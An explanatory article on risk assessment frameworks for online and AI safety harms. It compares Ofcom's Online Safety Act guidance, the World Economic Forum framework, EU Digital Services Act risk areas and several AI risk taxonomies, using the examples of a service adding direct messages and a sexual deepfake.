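# Risk assessment frameworks for digital and AI safety harms: how they are built, tested and matched to standards and law

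## What risk assessment means for online services and AI

A digital safety risk assessment is a structured examination of how an online service or AI system could hurt people, how likely and how serious each harm would be, and what the provider should do about it. Social media companies, search engines, game makers and AI developers carry out these assessments, some by choice and a growing number because the law requires it. A risk assessment framework is the method they follow. It sets out a sequence of steps, lists of things to look for, a scale for grading the findings, and rules about evidence. Regulators, industry groups and international bodies have each written frameworks, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

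### A social media service adds direct messages

Suppose a company runs a social media service where people post in public, and some of its users are under 18. It wants to add direct messages, so that any two users can write to each other privately. UK law requires the company to first assess whether adults could use the feature for grooming, which means building a relationship with a child in order to sexually abuse them. *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), a manual from the UK communications regulator Ofcom for the companies it oversees, gives direct messaging as an example of an added feature that obliges a provider to revise its risk assessment before making the change.

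*Harm* is injury to a person, a group or society, including injury to their rights. Here it is the abuse of a child and its psychological aftermath. UK law defines harm more narrowly, as physical or psychological harm. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks*, a review of the evidence on content that harms children, notes that such harm can also be cumulative or indirect. Ofcom expects the company to count victims who don't have an account, such as a child who has never opened the app but whose image two adults exchange on it by private message.

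*Risk* is the possibility of a harm, judged by how likely it is and how severe it would be. A risk can be high before anyone has been harmed. Ofcom tells providers that they may have to rate grooming as a medium or high risk based on a service's features alone, because offenders have exploited many kinds of service and it is hard to predict which they will use next.

A *risk factor* is a feature of a service, its users, its business model or an AI model that makes a harm more likely or worse. Direct messaging is one of 16 risk factors that Ofcom connects with grooming, and a company needs to assess it alongside the others because they can work in combination. An adult can identify children's accounts from profiles that show a photograph and an age. A recommender system, the software that suggests new people to follow, may then suggest one to the other. Shared connections make the adult look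 like part of the child's social circle. Direct messages allow regular contact out of public view, which is key to establishing a grooming relationship, and messages that delete themselves hide the record. Ofcom reports that offenders often make contact on public forums and then try to move to private messaging. Adding direct messaging to a service means they no longer have to draw the child to another service to do this.

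Ofcom's grading rule for grooming reflects this. The regulator normally expects a provider to record a high risk when children can use the service, other users can message them one to one, and at least one further condition holds, such as profiles that reveal who is probably a child. The service in this example already had such profiles and lacked only one-to-one messaging, so launching that feature is enough to raise its grade to high unless the company has strong reasons for a lower one.

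*Likelihood* means how probable or how frequent a harm is, over a stated period and in a stated population. "Grooming is unlikely" is too vague to use. Colleagues can check and dispute an estimate that 50 of the 100,000 children on the service would receive a sexual approach from an adult stranger in a year (the figures are invented). User complaints are an obvious source for such an estimate, but they can be misleading. Ofcom describes a hypothetical social media site with over 10 million monthly UK users that is high risk despite few reports of grooming. Outside experts, police cases and a newspaper investigation all point to grooming there, and younger children get past its minimum age of 16.

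*Severity*, which Ofcom calls impact, depends on how many people a harm affects, how serious it is for them, and whether anyone can put it right. Grooming may affect few children and still be severe because the harm to them is serious and hard to put right. Ofcom therefore allows a medium or high impact grade when the potential harm is severe but affects few people.

A *control* is a measure that lowers a risk. For example, the company could block messages from strangers to children by default. Snap, which runs Snapchat, promised Ofcom in 2026 that it would introduce such default settings, stop encouraging children to add strangers to their friendship groups, and use "highly effective age assurance" so that the protection reached all UK children. The age check matters because a default setting for children protects only the accounts that the company knows belong to children. Other controls,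 such as AI detection tools and direct chat controls, work on the conversation itself. Ofcom (2026) mentions both among the measures that Snap, Meta and Roblox have agreed to introduce.

*Inherent risk* is the risk before controls are counted, and *residual risk* is what remains with the controls in place. Suppose that stricter defaults cut the invented figure from 50 approaches a year to 5, all from adults who pose as teenagers. The inherent likelihood is then 50 in 100,000 children a year, and the residual likelihood is 5 in 100,000. The harm in each of the 5 remaining cases is as severe as before. The inherent figure shows how much depends on the defaults working, and the residual figure shows how much danger is left if they do. A *risk level*, the final grade such as negligible, low, medium or high, could describe either kind of risk, so readers need to know which one it refers to. Ofcom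 wants the level at the time of assessment, with existing controls counted.

### Risk to people and risk to the company

Large companies already used enterprise risk management to deal with whatever might stop the business from reaching its objectives, such as lawsuits, lost advertisers or a data breach. In *How effective risk management is paramount to fostering online safety*, Kurre, Sullivan and Bantourakis regard it as a useful starting point but note that it typically concentrates on the company's own interests. The teaching note *Human Rights Due Diligence* distinguishes more sharply between risks that a company causes to society and risks that factors in society cause to the company.

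For direct messages, assessing the risk to the firm and assessing the risk to users can give opposite answers. A manager who considers only the firm may see a few incidents a year, most of which will never become public, and a feature that keeps users on the app for longer, and could reasonably call the risk low. But a child who meets one of those adults suffers the same harm whether or not the press hears of it. A safety assessment therefore starts with the harm to users, or to bystanders who have never used the service. It treats the company's commercial interest as a possible cause of that harm. While Parliament was still debating the UK law, Ofcom suggested that providers examine how the financial incentives of their revenue model could increase the risk of hosting harmful content.

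This view comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles for states and companies that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. They are not legally binding by themselves. Under them, a company should carry out *human rights due diligence*, a continuing process of finding out how its activities affect people's rights, acting on the findings, tracking the results and communicating them. The principles let a company include this process in its enterprise risk management, provided it covers risks to rights-holders as well as material risks to the company. They also call for an assessment before a product launch. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to interpreting the principles, gives severity more weight than probability and uses probability mainly to help decide which potential harms to deal with first.

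The guide already described the two kinds of risk as growing closer together, and legislators have since brought them closer. Ofcom can fine a provider that fails in its duties up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, which gives the firm a financial reason to care about grooming. But Ofcom imposes the fine for the breach of a duty, not for the injury, so a company that tracked only its exposure to fines would still not be measuring harm to people.

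### From voluntary practice to law

Until recently, companies assessed these risks only if they chose to. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Safety Risk Assessment in Action* (2023) contains a good sample of what they did. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, launched principles in 2008 on protecting free expression and privacy when governments make demands of companies. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry group, drew up 35 practices for handling harmful content and conduct, and ten of its companies assessed themselves against these practices in 2022. The Aotearoa New Zealand Code of Practice for Online Safety and Harms is a voluntary industry code. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, offered start-ups a questionnaire to help them build safety into their products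 from the beginning.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings, published these examples in May 2023 alongside its own general framework, a cycle of steps for any service and any kind of harm. It worked through the Global Coalition for Digital Safety, a group that includes companies, regulators and civil society organisations. A director at Ofcom, the British regulator, and the head of the DTSP signed the foreword with Forum staff. Ofcom thus helped to shape this voluntary framework while it was preparing to enforce a compulsory one.

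The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess "systemic risks". The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services that let users share content with one another, from global platforms to one-person sites. All of them must assess the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also assess risks to children. Under the earlier British rules for video-sharing platforms, Ofcom could only encourage companies to assess risks. For the new regime, it proposed a four-stage method in line with established practice, including ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management.

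Platforms still make voluntary promises alongside their legal duties. In 2026, Ofcom pressed six platforms to protect children better. Five agreed to notify it whenever they update a risk assessment, which the Act does not require. The sixth, TikTok, said it would notify Ofcom where the law required it. The five platforms' promise matters in cases like the direct messages, because Ofcom can then learn of a new feature before children have it.

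Risk assessment methods for AI developed alongside those for online services and have since become a separate field. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their uses. It places separate duties on companies that make *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 gives those companies one way to meet these duties. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from the Digital Services Act, to mean large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

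The terms used in the grooming case also apply to AI, but they are harder to apply to general-purpose models. An AI tutor in a particular school has a known purpose and known users, so an *impact assessment* can examine how it affects those pupils and their rights. The developer of a general-purpose model knows much less about where it will be used. If the model can write convincingly like a thirteen-year-old, that ability is a risk factor for grooming on messaging services the developer has never heard of.

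### Product assessments, maturity assessments and audits

Companies and their advisers use "assessment" for at least three activities, and the Forum's case studies mix them. A product risk assessment judges the risk of a service or feature, for example that the risk of grooming through direct messages is high. A maturity assessment grades an organisation on how established, documented and regularly reviewed its processes are. In an audit, an independent party checks whether the company followed its assessment method, whether the evidence supports the grade, and whether the listed controls exist and work.

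The 2022 DTSP exercise was a maturity assessment. It used a five-step scale, from "ad hoc", for practices that are incomplete, informal or inconsistent, to "optimized". An assessor using it would check whether a company consults its safety staff before launching features, and could give the same rating however risky those features were. The World Economic Forum says the exercise "is not a product risk assessment tool". It was also not an audit, because the companies rated themselves and the scale had no objective criteria for each practice.

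The quality of a service's safety processes does not by itself determine its level of risk, as two of the hypothetical services in Ofcom's guidance illustrate. A video platform with around 10 million monthly UK users has extensive, sophisticated safety measures that have reduced hateful content to 0.01% of views, but it is still rated high risk for hate. If each user watched 100 videos a month, that share would amount to 100,000 monthly views of hateful content. A local sports site run by one volunteer for about 5,000 monthly users has only periodic checks and a basic reporting system. Its processes would score poorly in a maturity assessment, yet it is low risk for grooming, partly because it has no direct messages.

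Audits are easier to distinguish from product assessments, because an audit's results can be used as evidence in an assessment. Ofcom lists the outcomes of external audits among the evidence that large services, and those with several risk factors for a harm, should consider when they grade their risks. The GNI's review is harder to classify because it resembles an audit but covers how a company handles government demands across its operations. Independent assessors examine the company's policies and a selection of cases, including non-public material, and the GNI's board then decides whether the company is implementing the principles in good faith and improving over time. The World Economic Forum notes that this review is also not a risk assessment, and a company can pass it without anyone having graded the risk of any of its products.

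## The assessment cycle, step by step

Most frameworks for assessing a product arrange the work as a cycle. A company looks for ways its service could hurt people, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked, and starts again when something changes. The World Economic Forum's 2023 framework and Ofcom's guidance on illegal content both follow this pattern. The Forum wrote a short set of questions for any service in any country, while Ofcom wrote detailed instructions for companies that must comply with UK law. A plan to add direct messages to a social media service with users under 18 would be assessed rather differently under each.

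### The World Economic Forum's framework

The framework takes up two pages of the World Economic Forum's 49-page report, and case studies fill most of the rest. Its ten lead authors came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, the regulators Ofcom and eSafety, the GNI, the DTSP, the human rights consultancy BSR, and ActiveFence and Crisp, two firms that sell intelligence about online threats. They call the framework "harm and service-agnostic", say it is not a tool for complying with regulation, and offer it as a starting point and a common language.

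Governance sits at the centre of the diagram, with five stages around it. The governance questions cover who is accountable for safety inside the company, how it keeps improving its approach, and how it secures a dedicated budget. For direct messages, a good answer would identify both a person with the authority to delay the launch and a budget for the moderators who will read the reports. The Forum provides questions for each stage but lets the company decide what to document, so the inputs and outputs described here are inferred from those questions.

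The core question in the first step, *Identify risk*, is how the company finds, sorts and ranks its risk factors. Example questions include how it evaluates the likelihood and severity of potential harms, how it judges the risks inherent in its business model, and how it involves people from outside the company. The inputs are facts about the service, its users, where they live and how the company stores their data, plus what outside groups know. The team planning direct messages would list the service's risk factors for grooming, and might add a management target for new connections. The output is a ranked list of risks, probably with grooming near the top. The Forum gives no method for ranking them.

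At the *reduce risk* stage, the company uses that list to change the product before anyone gets hurt. The core question is which design decisions and safety mechanisms lower the risk. The Forum's examples include how the company uses pre-launch assessments, live experiments and outside audits, how it meets the particular needs of minors and marginalised groups, and how it balances age and identity checks against anonymity and free expression. The output might be a default setting that stops strangers from messaging children, plus an age check to make the default reliable. However, an age check that catches adults posing as teenagers also collects information from adults with good reasons to stay anonymous.

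*Mitigate harm* covers harm that occurs despite efforts to prevent it. The core question is how the company detects harmful content or conduct and responds to it. Example questions cover how it removes content, suspends accounts and stops harm from spreading. The inputs are user reports and detection signals, and the outputs are decisions, such as blocking a conversation or suspending an adult's account. The Forum lists automated detection under both this stage and the previous one, so two companies could file the same tool for spotting grooming conversations under different stages.

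The core question in the *repair harm* stage is what mechanisms the company has to repair harm. Examples include how it escalates severe or systematic problems, handles complaints and appeals, directs people to support, and consults those affected. The stage takes in confirmed cases and complaints and produces help for victims and corrected mistakes. A child whom an adult has groomed through direct messages may need specialist support and someone at the company who will pass the case to the police. An uncle whose account the company wrongly suspended for messaging his niece needs a way to appeal.

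The last stage is *report*. Its core question is how the company monitors the impact of harm and fixes the systemic problems that let it recur. The Forum suggests looking at which internal and public reports the company produces, which performance indicators it uses (such as accuracy and turnaround time), and how the results lead to changes in the product. The company uses the figures from the earlier stages to produce a published report and a list of changes. For example, if most of the adults who approached children had found them through friend suggestions, the company would change its recommender system. It would then return to identifying risks, because its service would be slightly different.

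### Ofcom's four steps

On 25 June 2026 Ofcom issued version 2.0 of its guidance, *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2026), the source of the grooming rules described earlier. Digital Watch's *UK regulator proposes updates to Online Safety Act guidance* attributes the revision to new priority offences on serious self-harm and cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted image of genitals). Priority offences are those the Online Safety Act singles out for providers to assess. There are more than 130, which Ofcom sorts into 18 kinds, including terrorism, fraud, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

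Ofcom recommends four steps and specifies the records that each should leave.

| Step | What the provider does | Essential records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the kinds of illegal content | Goes through the 18 kinds, considers other illegal content, and uses Ofcom's Risk Profiles, which link features of services to harms, to find its own risk factors | Confirmation that it consulted the Risk Profiles; the risk factors that apply |
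| 2. Assess the risk of harm | Judges the likelihood and impact of each kind, takes existing controls into account, and assigns a risk level | The evidence and how it led to each level; the effect of existing controls; any further characteristics of the service that matter; each level, with an explanation |
| 3. Decide measures, implement and record | Checks Ofcom's Codes of Practice, chooses safety measures and puts them in place | The complete assessment; the measures in the Codes that it has taken, plans to take or does not plan to take; any alternatives, with evidence that they meet the legal duties |
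| 4. Report, review and update | Reports to the company's governance bodies, monitors its measures and the residual risk, and keeps the assessment current | A written yearly review cycle and the name of the person responsible; confirmation that the findings reached the governance bodies |

For the social media company, step 1 begins with a yes-or-no questionnaire about the service. The answer about direct messaging changes from no to yes, while the answers about child users and visible profiles stay the same. The team has to ask how the change affects every kind of illegal content, even if it started out thinking only of grooming, because private messages can also carry investment scams and cyberflashing.

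In step 2, Ofcom expects every provider to look at basic evidence such as user complaints, past incidents and data about its users. Users can't yet have complained about a new feature, so much of the useful evidence will have to come from product tests, outside experts and the experience of similar services. The company then assigns its grades. A service where users share content with each other needs 21 grades, one for each of the 18 kinds and one each for grooming, images of child sexual abuse and links to such images. It also needs a collective grade for other illegal content. Ofcom's Risk Level Tables point to a high grade for grooming.

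In step 3, the risk grades help determine which measures in the Codes of Practice apply to a service. Some measures apply to every service, and others only to services of a certain size, with certain features, or with a medium or high risk of one or more kinds of harm. A provider that takes all the measures applicable to it counts as complying with the related safety duties, which Ofcom compares to a safe harbour. It can choose different measures, but then it must explain in writing how they meet the duties, and it must consider users' privacy and freedom of expression. The provider also records any applicable measure it decides not to take. This record would matter if an adult later groomed a child in a way that the missing measure would have prevented. Where the Codes leave some of the risk in place, Ofcom encourages providers to go further.

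In step 4, after the launch, the company monitors whether its measures work, for instance by counting how many adult strangers still reach children. The company also records who carried out the assessment, who approved it and when. Someone investigating a later failure could use the full record to establish what the company knew about direct messages before it released them. Services in Category 1 or Category 2A, two groups with extra duties under the Act, must send Ofcom a copy and publish a summary. Other providers must keep the record but have no such duty to send it to Ofcom.

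### What starts a new assessment

A provider with a new service has three months to complete its first assessment. Ofcom describes three events that should then prompt the provider to review it.

One trigger for a review is the passage of time. The Act requires only "appropriate steps" to keep an assessment up to date, which Ofcom interprets as a review at least every 12 months. The review can be brief if little has changed. It is meant to catch gradual changes in the service, technology or users' behaviour that no single decision would have brought to anyone's attention.

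A provider must also review its assessment when Ofcom makes a significant change to a Risk Profile that relates to its service. For example, if Ofcom made such a change because new evidence linked an existing feature with grooming, every provider with that feature would have to review and update its assessment, even if it had not changed its own product for years.

The remaining trigger is a significant change that the provider plans to make to the design or operation of its service. This rule covers direct messaging, and in practice it can mean reassessing the whole service. Ofcom's examples include giving a recommender system a different goal, adding end-to-end encryption, moving the button for reporting content, changing owner, and changing the number of employees in a way that affects the company's ability to deal with risk. Dropping an existing safety measure may also count. A fairly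 minor alteration to a very large service can be significant when the same alteration to a small one would not be. Very minor or routine changes are exempt, which leaves providers some room for judgement and for misjudging changes in their own favour.

### What each method misses

Ofcom's four steps include no stage for repair. They use user complaints mainly as evidence of how likely a harm is and how badly it affects people. The company can't ignore complaints and appeals, because the Act covers them under separate duties. But a team that followed only the four steps could finish its assessment of direct messages without deciding who would help a groomed child or hear the uncle's appeal. The Forum's framework would give both questions to the same team.

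The Forum's scope is also wider. Ofcom's illegal content assessment concerns offences under UK law, so a message that encourages a teenager to starve herself may fall outside the 18 kinds and belong in the separate children's risk assessment, which has its own record. The Forum's framework would put it on the same list as other harms. The Forum also wants companies to consider effects on privacy, access to information and freedom of expression throughout, whereas Ofcom's four steps address freedom of expression mainly when a provider departs from the Codes.

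The Forum's framework has no rating scale and no thresholds. Two companies could add the same messaging feature, answer every question honestly, follow every rule of the framework, and still reach different ratings for grooming, one moderate and one severe. Ofcom's tables would normally lead both to the same high grade. The Forum's framework itself also contains no fixed list of harms, so a team could overlook fraud, and it doesn't specify dates or events that require a company to repeat the assessment. Pre-launch assessment appears only as an example under *reduce risk*.

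A less obvious weakness is the wording of the questions, many of which are about which processes or mechanisms "are in place". A company can answer by accurately describing its moderation department without reaching a conclusion about direct messages. Such answers belong in a maturity assessment. Ofcom makes this harder by requiring a grade and an evidence-based explanation for each kind of content, though a determined company could still write a weak explanation.

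The two methods are compatible. Ofcom lets providers use their own method if they justify a separate risk level for each kind of illegal content. A company could organise its work around the Forum's stages and add Ofcom's list, grades, records and triggers, though for a service in the UK those additions would be most of the work.

### The Forum's later papers on metrics and interventions

The Forum has published the three companion papers it promised in 2023: a typology of online harms, a paper on metrics and a report on interventions. The last two add detail on parts of the cycle that the original framework covered only briefly.

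The World Economic Forum's *Making a Difference* (2024) builds on the framework and sorts measurements into three groups. Impact metrics describe harm to people, including how many it affected, how severely, for how long, and whether anyone could put it right. Risk metrics describe conditions that make harm more likely, such as the proportion of users who are children or the prevalence of harmful content. Process metrics describe how well the company's systems perform, such as how fast it responds to reports or how many appeals succeed. For direct messages, the company could count the children who received sexual approaches, the adults who tried to message children they didn't know, and the hours between a child's report and a decision.

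The grouping is helpful mainly because it separates results for children from the performance of the moderation team, but the risk and process metrics overlap. Moderation accuracy and the time a company takes to make handling a new threat part of its routine work both appear in each group. The Forum lists company data as the source for every risk and process metric, so outsiders depend on the company for most of the figures. It recommends independent evaluation of how well safety processes work and better access to data for researchers.

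The Forum acknowledges an "absence of comparable and agreed metrics" and points out that even a simple count of takedowns can mean different things at different companies. A fall in reports of harassment may show that a service has become safer, or that users have stopped trusting the reporting system. Faster removal of content may come from better moderation or from excessive censorship. The Forum also warns of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company rewarded its moderators for closing reports about direct messages within an hour, some would close them after a glance, and the response time would improve while children became no safer. The Forum's paper sets no thresholds, so a company that collected every metric in it would still have to decide what counts as high risk.

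The World Economic Forum's *The Intervention Journey* (2025) covers the choice of safety measures in four phases: identification, design, implementation, and a final phase that combines feedback, measurement and transparency. According to the Tech Coalition's page about it, the report contains seven case studies, including the coalition's own Lantern programme, through which companies share warning signs of child abuse across platforms. Such a programme could help with direct messages, because an adult banned from one service for grooming may move to another.

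The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the digital safety journey* (2025), an article about the report, focuses mainly on small and medium-sized companies, which often lack money and specialist staff and have the same few employees doing several jobs. The article advises them to share tools and knowledge with other organisations, and stresses teaching users how to report problems and use safety features. But none of the four phases is about repairing harm, so a small company that adopted this later, more practical guide instead of the 2023 framework would lose the stage that most clearly distinguishes the Forum's approach from Ofcom's.

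The most recent addition deals with dangers that arise outside the company. The World Economic Forum's *Preparing for the Future* (2026) observes that many organisations already assess their own new features and policies but can still be surprised by new technology or tactics. Its six elements of foresight include looking for early signals, modelling how a harm could develop, testing whether the company is ready, and setting up early warnings. In one example relevant to private messages, offenders can use AI characters to build rapport with many people at once, learn personal details and slowly encourage secrecy, without any single message necessarily breaking a rule. The risk of grooming on the service could rise sharply within a year even if the company changed nothing. The yearly review under Ofcom's rules should pick this up, but a company with an early-warning system might notice it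 months sooner.

### Whether anyone uses the Forum's framework

There appears to be no public example of a company using the World Economic Forum's framework to assess a service from beginning to end. The Forum's current web page on the project, *Digital Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, restates the stages but names no organisation that uses them.

The 2023 case studies don't show that the framework changed anyone's decisions. The Forum explains that the DTSP's practices span the framework's phases and that human rights due diligence includes all of them, but the DTSP assessments and the GNI's principles are both older than the framework. The case study of a search engine used Microsoft's own method for assessing AI. These examples show that the stages can describe work that companies were already doing, which is some evidence that the stages are sensible.

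Its backers have promoted it since. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2023, the DTSP urged adopting a risk assessment framework with the same sequence of identifying, reducing, mitigating, repairing and reporting, according to Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Next-Gen Education*. Companies seldom publish their internal methods, so some may well have borrowed from the framework without saying so. For now, its clearest documented influence is on the Forum's own paper about metrics.

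## Lists of harms and risk factors

A company can only rate the risks it has thought of, and a team that starts without a list may think of little more than the harms it dealt with last year. Many frameworks therefore supply a *taxonomy*, an ordered list of categories. One taxonomy covers harms, such as grooming or fraud, and another covers risk factors, such as direct messages or a large number of child users. To identify risks, the team takes each harm in turn and considers whether each factor could help cause it on the company's service. Every pair in which the factor could plausibly contribute to the harm becomes a risk to rate.

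### Crossing the lists

Ofcom has done much of this work in advance for services where users share content with one another. Its Risk Profiles name the kinds of illegal harm that its evidence links most strongly with each factor. A small part of the resulting grid looks like this:

| | Direct messaging | Re-posting or forwarding | Sharing location | Posting goods for sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Linked | – | Linked | – |
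| Intimate image abuse | Linked | Linked | – | – |
| Fraud | Linked | – | – | Linked |

Each link stands for a sequence of events. For the link between re-posting and intimate image abuse, someone posts a naked picture of a former partner, strangers forward it, and the victim has to get each copy taken down separately, often from several services.

A dash means only that Ofcom's evidence linking a risk factor to a harm is weak or absent. Ofcom also leaves out links that it inferred only because two harms resemble each other. For example, it does not mark re-posting as a main factor for fraud, although people can forward a fraudulent investment offer to their relatives.

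Ofcom wants one grade for each harm, not one for each pairing of a harm with a risk factor. This saves a great deal of work, but a single "high" for fraud doesn't show whether the danger comes mainly from private messages or from the marketplace, so the written explanation has to make that clear.

Crossing harms with risk factors works only if the two are listed separately. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that AI risk catalogues often mix them, listing "dataset bias" and a lack of team diversity alongside discriminatory outcomes. Only the discriminatory outcomes are a harm. The other two are possible causes of it, so a team that rated all three would count the same harm three times.

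### What the harm lists sort by

The World Economic Forum's typology of online harms groups them by how people encounter them, under the headings *content* (what people see or share), *contact* (who reaches them) and *conduct* (how people behave). The Forum's Global Coalition for Digital Safety based it on human rights principles. The Coalition wanted a common language because differing interpretations of terms such as cyberbullying and hate speech had made it harder to work together. The three headings are easy to remember but overlap a lot. For example, when an adult approaches a child online and persuades the child to send a picture, the approach is contact and the picture is content.

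Ofcom's list sorts by criminal offence. Its 18 kinds are:

- terrorism; hate; foreign interference
- child sexual exploitation and abuse; sexual exploitation of adults; extreme pornography; intimate image abuse; cyberflashing
- harassment, stalking, threats and abuse; controlling or coercive behaviour; encouraging or assisting suicide and serious self-harm
- human trafficking; unlawful immigration
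- fraud and financial offences; proceeds of crime
- drugs; weapons; animal cruelty

The categories of illegal content vary greatly in how many offences they cover. The weapons category includes offences from nine Acts and Orders, the earliest from 1959, while animal cruelty and cyberflashing cover one offence each. "Other illegal content" covers the remaining offences.

Article 34(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act sorts by what the law wants to protect. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and it names four areas of systemic risk:

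- (a) the spread of illegal content
- (b) negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- (c) negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- (d) negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for people's physical and mental well-being

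EU legislators defined the four areas, and the national regulators who enforce the Act report each year on the risks in them. These regulators work together in the European Board for Digital Services, whose second report (2026) drew on the published risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines, along with audits, research and submissions from civil society. It also included some risks that the companies had not identified, if several independent experts had corroborated them. The areas overlap by design. Children, for example, appear in (b) as holders of rights and in (d) as people who need protection.

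Lists for AI come from a wider range of authors. The largest is a database built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their partners. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, it holds more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Its *domain taxonomy* sorts them by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from unfair discrimination to AI welfare. Its *causal taxonomy* sorts the same risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The current edition is version 4, from December 2025. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the database keeps the wording of its sources, so the same risk can appear several times under different names, and the total overstates the number of distinct risks.

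NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, is much shorter. NIST drew it up with the help of a public working group and settled on 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
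- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems that come in with other companies' parts

The profile has no single principle of sorting. Environmental impacts are a kind of damage, while third-party components are a place where problems start.

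Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, sorts risks by what an auditor can test. It built its taxonomy from audits of more than 50 systems in 12 sectors, including healthcare, policing and agriculture. Version 3.0.0, of July 2026, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Each subcategory is one risk. Eticas splits a risk in two if assessing it would take two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together. Under each risk, it records the *mechanisms* by which the risk surfaces. For example, worse outcomes for a protected group can surface as poorer service, unequal access to jobs and credit, or a design that shuts out disabled people.

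This makes the list practical for auditors, but their experience also limits it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found that the list covered seven of NIST's 12 risks directly and four in part. It missed intellectual property because, they explain, a system audit can't measure copyright and patent questions. Outsiders can't check the whole list, because Eticas has published only the 32 subcategories it considers established.

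A list can also start from the company's losses. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) divides threats to and from AI systems into nine domains, such as misuse, poisoned training data and theft of intellectual property. To put a price on these threats, it links each domain to types of business loss, including legal costs and damage to reputation.

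### One sexual deepfake in seven lists

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague to an AI tool, which produces a realistic picture of her naked. He then posts the picture on a large social media service. Where this case is placed in each list below is partly a matter of judgement, especially for the Forum and Eticas, because none of the seven lists was written for this case alone.

| List | Where the deepfake belongs |
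|---|---|
| World Economic Forum | Content (the picture) and conduct (making and posting it); contact as well if he uses it to threaten her |
| Ofcom | Intimate image abuse; child sexual abuse material if she is under 18 |
| Article 34(1) | (a) illegal content, (b) private life and (d) gender-based violence; possibly (c) if she is a politician |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", in the domain of malicious actors |
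| NIST profile | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Probably "Harmful Misuse", under security and misuse |
| Huwyler | "Deepfake Generation", under misuse |

The picture fits a category in every list, and the AI lists mostly classify the problem as a person misusing a tool. The lists differ in which part of the event they cover. The offences that Ofcom lists under intimate image abuse involve sharing a picture or threatening to share it, so they would not apply if the man had only kept the picture on his laptop. The MIT, NIST and Huwyler categories all cover making the picture, which is the part that the developer of the AI tool can do most about.

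The victim's age matters most in Ofcom's list. A sexual deepfake of an adult colleague and one of a 17-year-old apprentice are different kinds of illegal content, each with its own grade and table of conditions. The MIT domain taxonomy puts sexual imagery of either person beside plagiarism and impersonation for money, because it groups ways of using AI to gain an advantage over someone else. A company that assigned work by the MIT headings might well give the deepfake to its fraud team.

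The causal taxonomy classifies this case as caused by a human, intentionally, after deployment. If a user had innocently asked for a picture of an actress at the beach and the tool had returned a nude, the result could be just as humiliating, but the AI system would have caused it unintentionally. The first case calls for measures against abusive users, and the second for changes to the model.

A sexual deepfake can fall under three or four of the risk areas in Article 34(1) at once. The European Board for Digital Services reports that such deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some of the largest services. TikTok assessed AI-generated sexual images of this kind under gender-based violence, while some civil society groups linked images that make people appear unclothed to illegal activities. National laws differ for now, so the same image may be illegal content in one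 country but not in its neighbour, although it is a risk of gender-based violence in both. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of manipulated intimate images by June 2027.

Huwyler's list matches the others on the act but differs on whom it harms. It describes the business impact of misuse as mainly reputational and legal, so a company that followed it could rate the deepfake low if a lawsuit or news story was unlikely.

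### Risk factors in UK and EU law

Ofcom's risk factors come from its Register of Risks, a review of evidence gathered over four years about how illegal harms arise online and whom they affect. The Risk Profiles are a short extract of the factors with the strongest links to harm. A provider of a service where users share content answers 23 yes-or-no questions, and each yes adds at least one factor to its list.

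Seven of the questions are about the *type of service*: social media, messaging, gaming, pornography, discussion forums, marketplaces and file-sharing. One is about *child users*. The other 15 are about *functions*, including anonymous posting, group messages, livestreaming, encryption, hyperlinks and recommender systems. Ofcom briefly explains how each factor can lead to harm. For example, people who post anonymously may lose their inhibitions, livestreams are hard to moderate because they happen in real time, and file-sharing sites let offenders store folders of intimate pictures and share links to them elsewhere.

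Every provider also has to consider three general factors. The first is the make-up of its *user base*. Women and girls, for instance, suffer disproportionately from stalking, intimate image abuse and cyberflashing. The second is its *business model*. A service that earns money from engagement may encourage hateful posts because people react to them, and fraudsters can pay to boost their posts. The third is its *commercial profile*, which covers the company's size, age and speed of growth. A start-up may have nobody who knows how to detect child abuse images, and a service that doubles its users in a year may have too few moderators. Offenders may choose such services for that reason.

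Search engines have a separate, shorter profile, which covers the type of search engine, child users, search suggestions and image search, plus the same three general factors. Search suggestions are included because they can lead people to methods of suicide they had not searched for.

Article 34(2) of the Digital Services Act takes a different approach. The largest platforms and search engines must consider how their risks are influenced by five things they run themselves:

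- recommender systems and other relevant algorithms
- content moderation systems
- terms and conditions, and how the company enforces them
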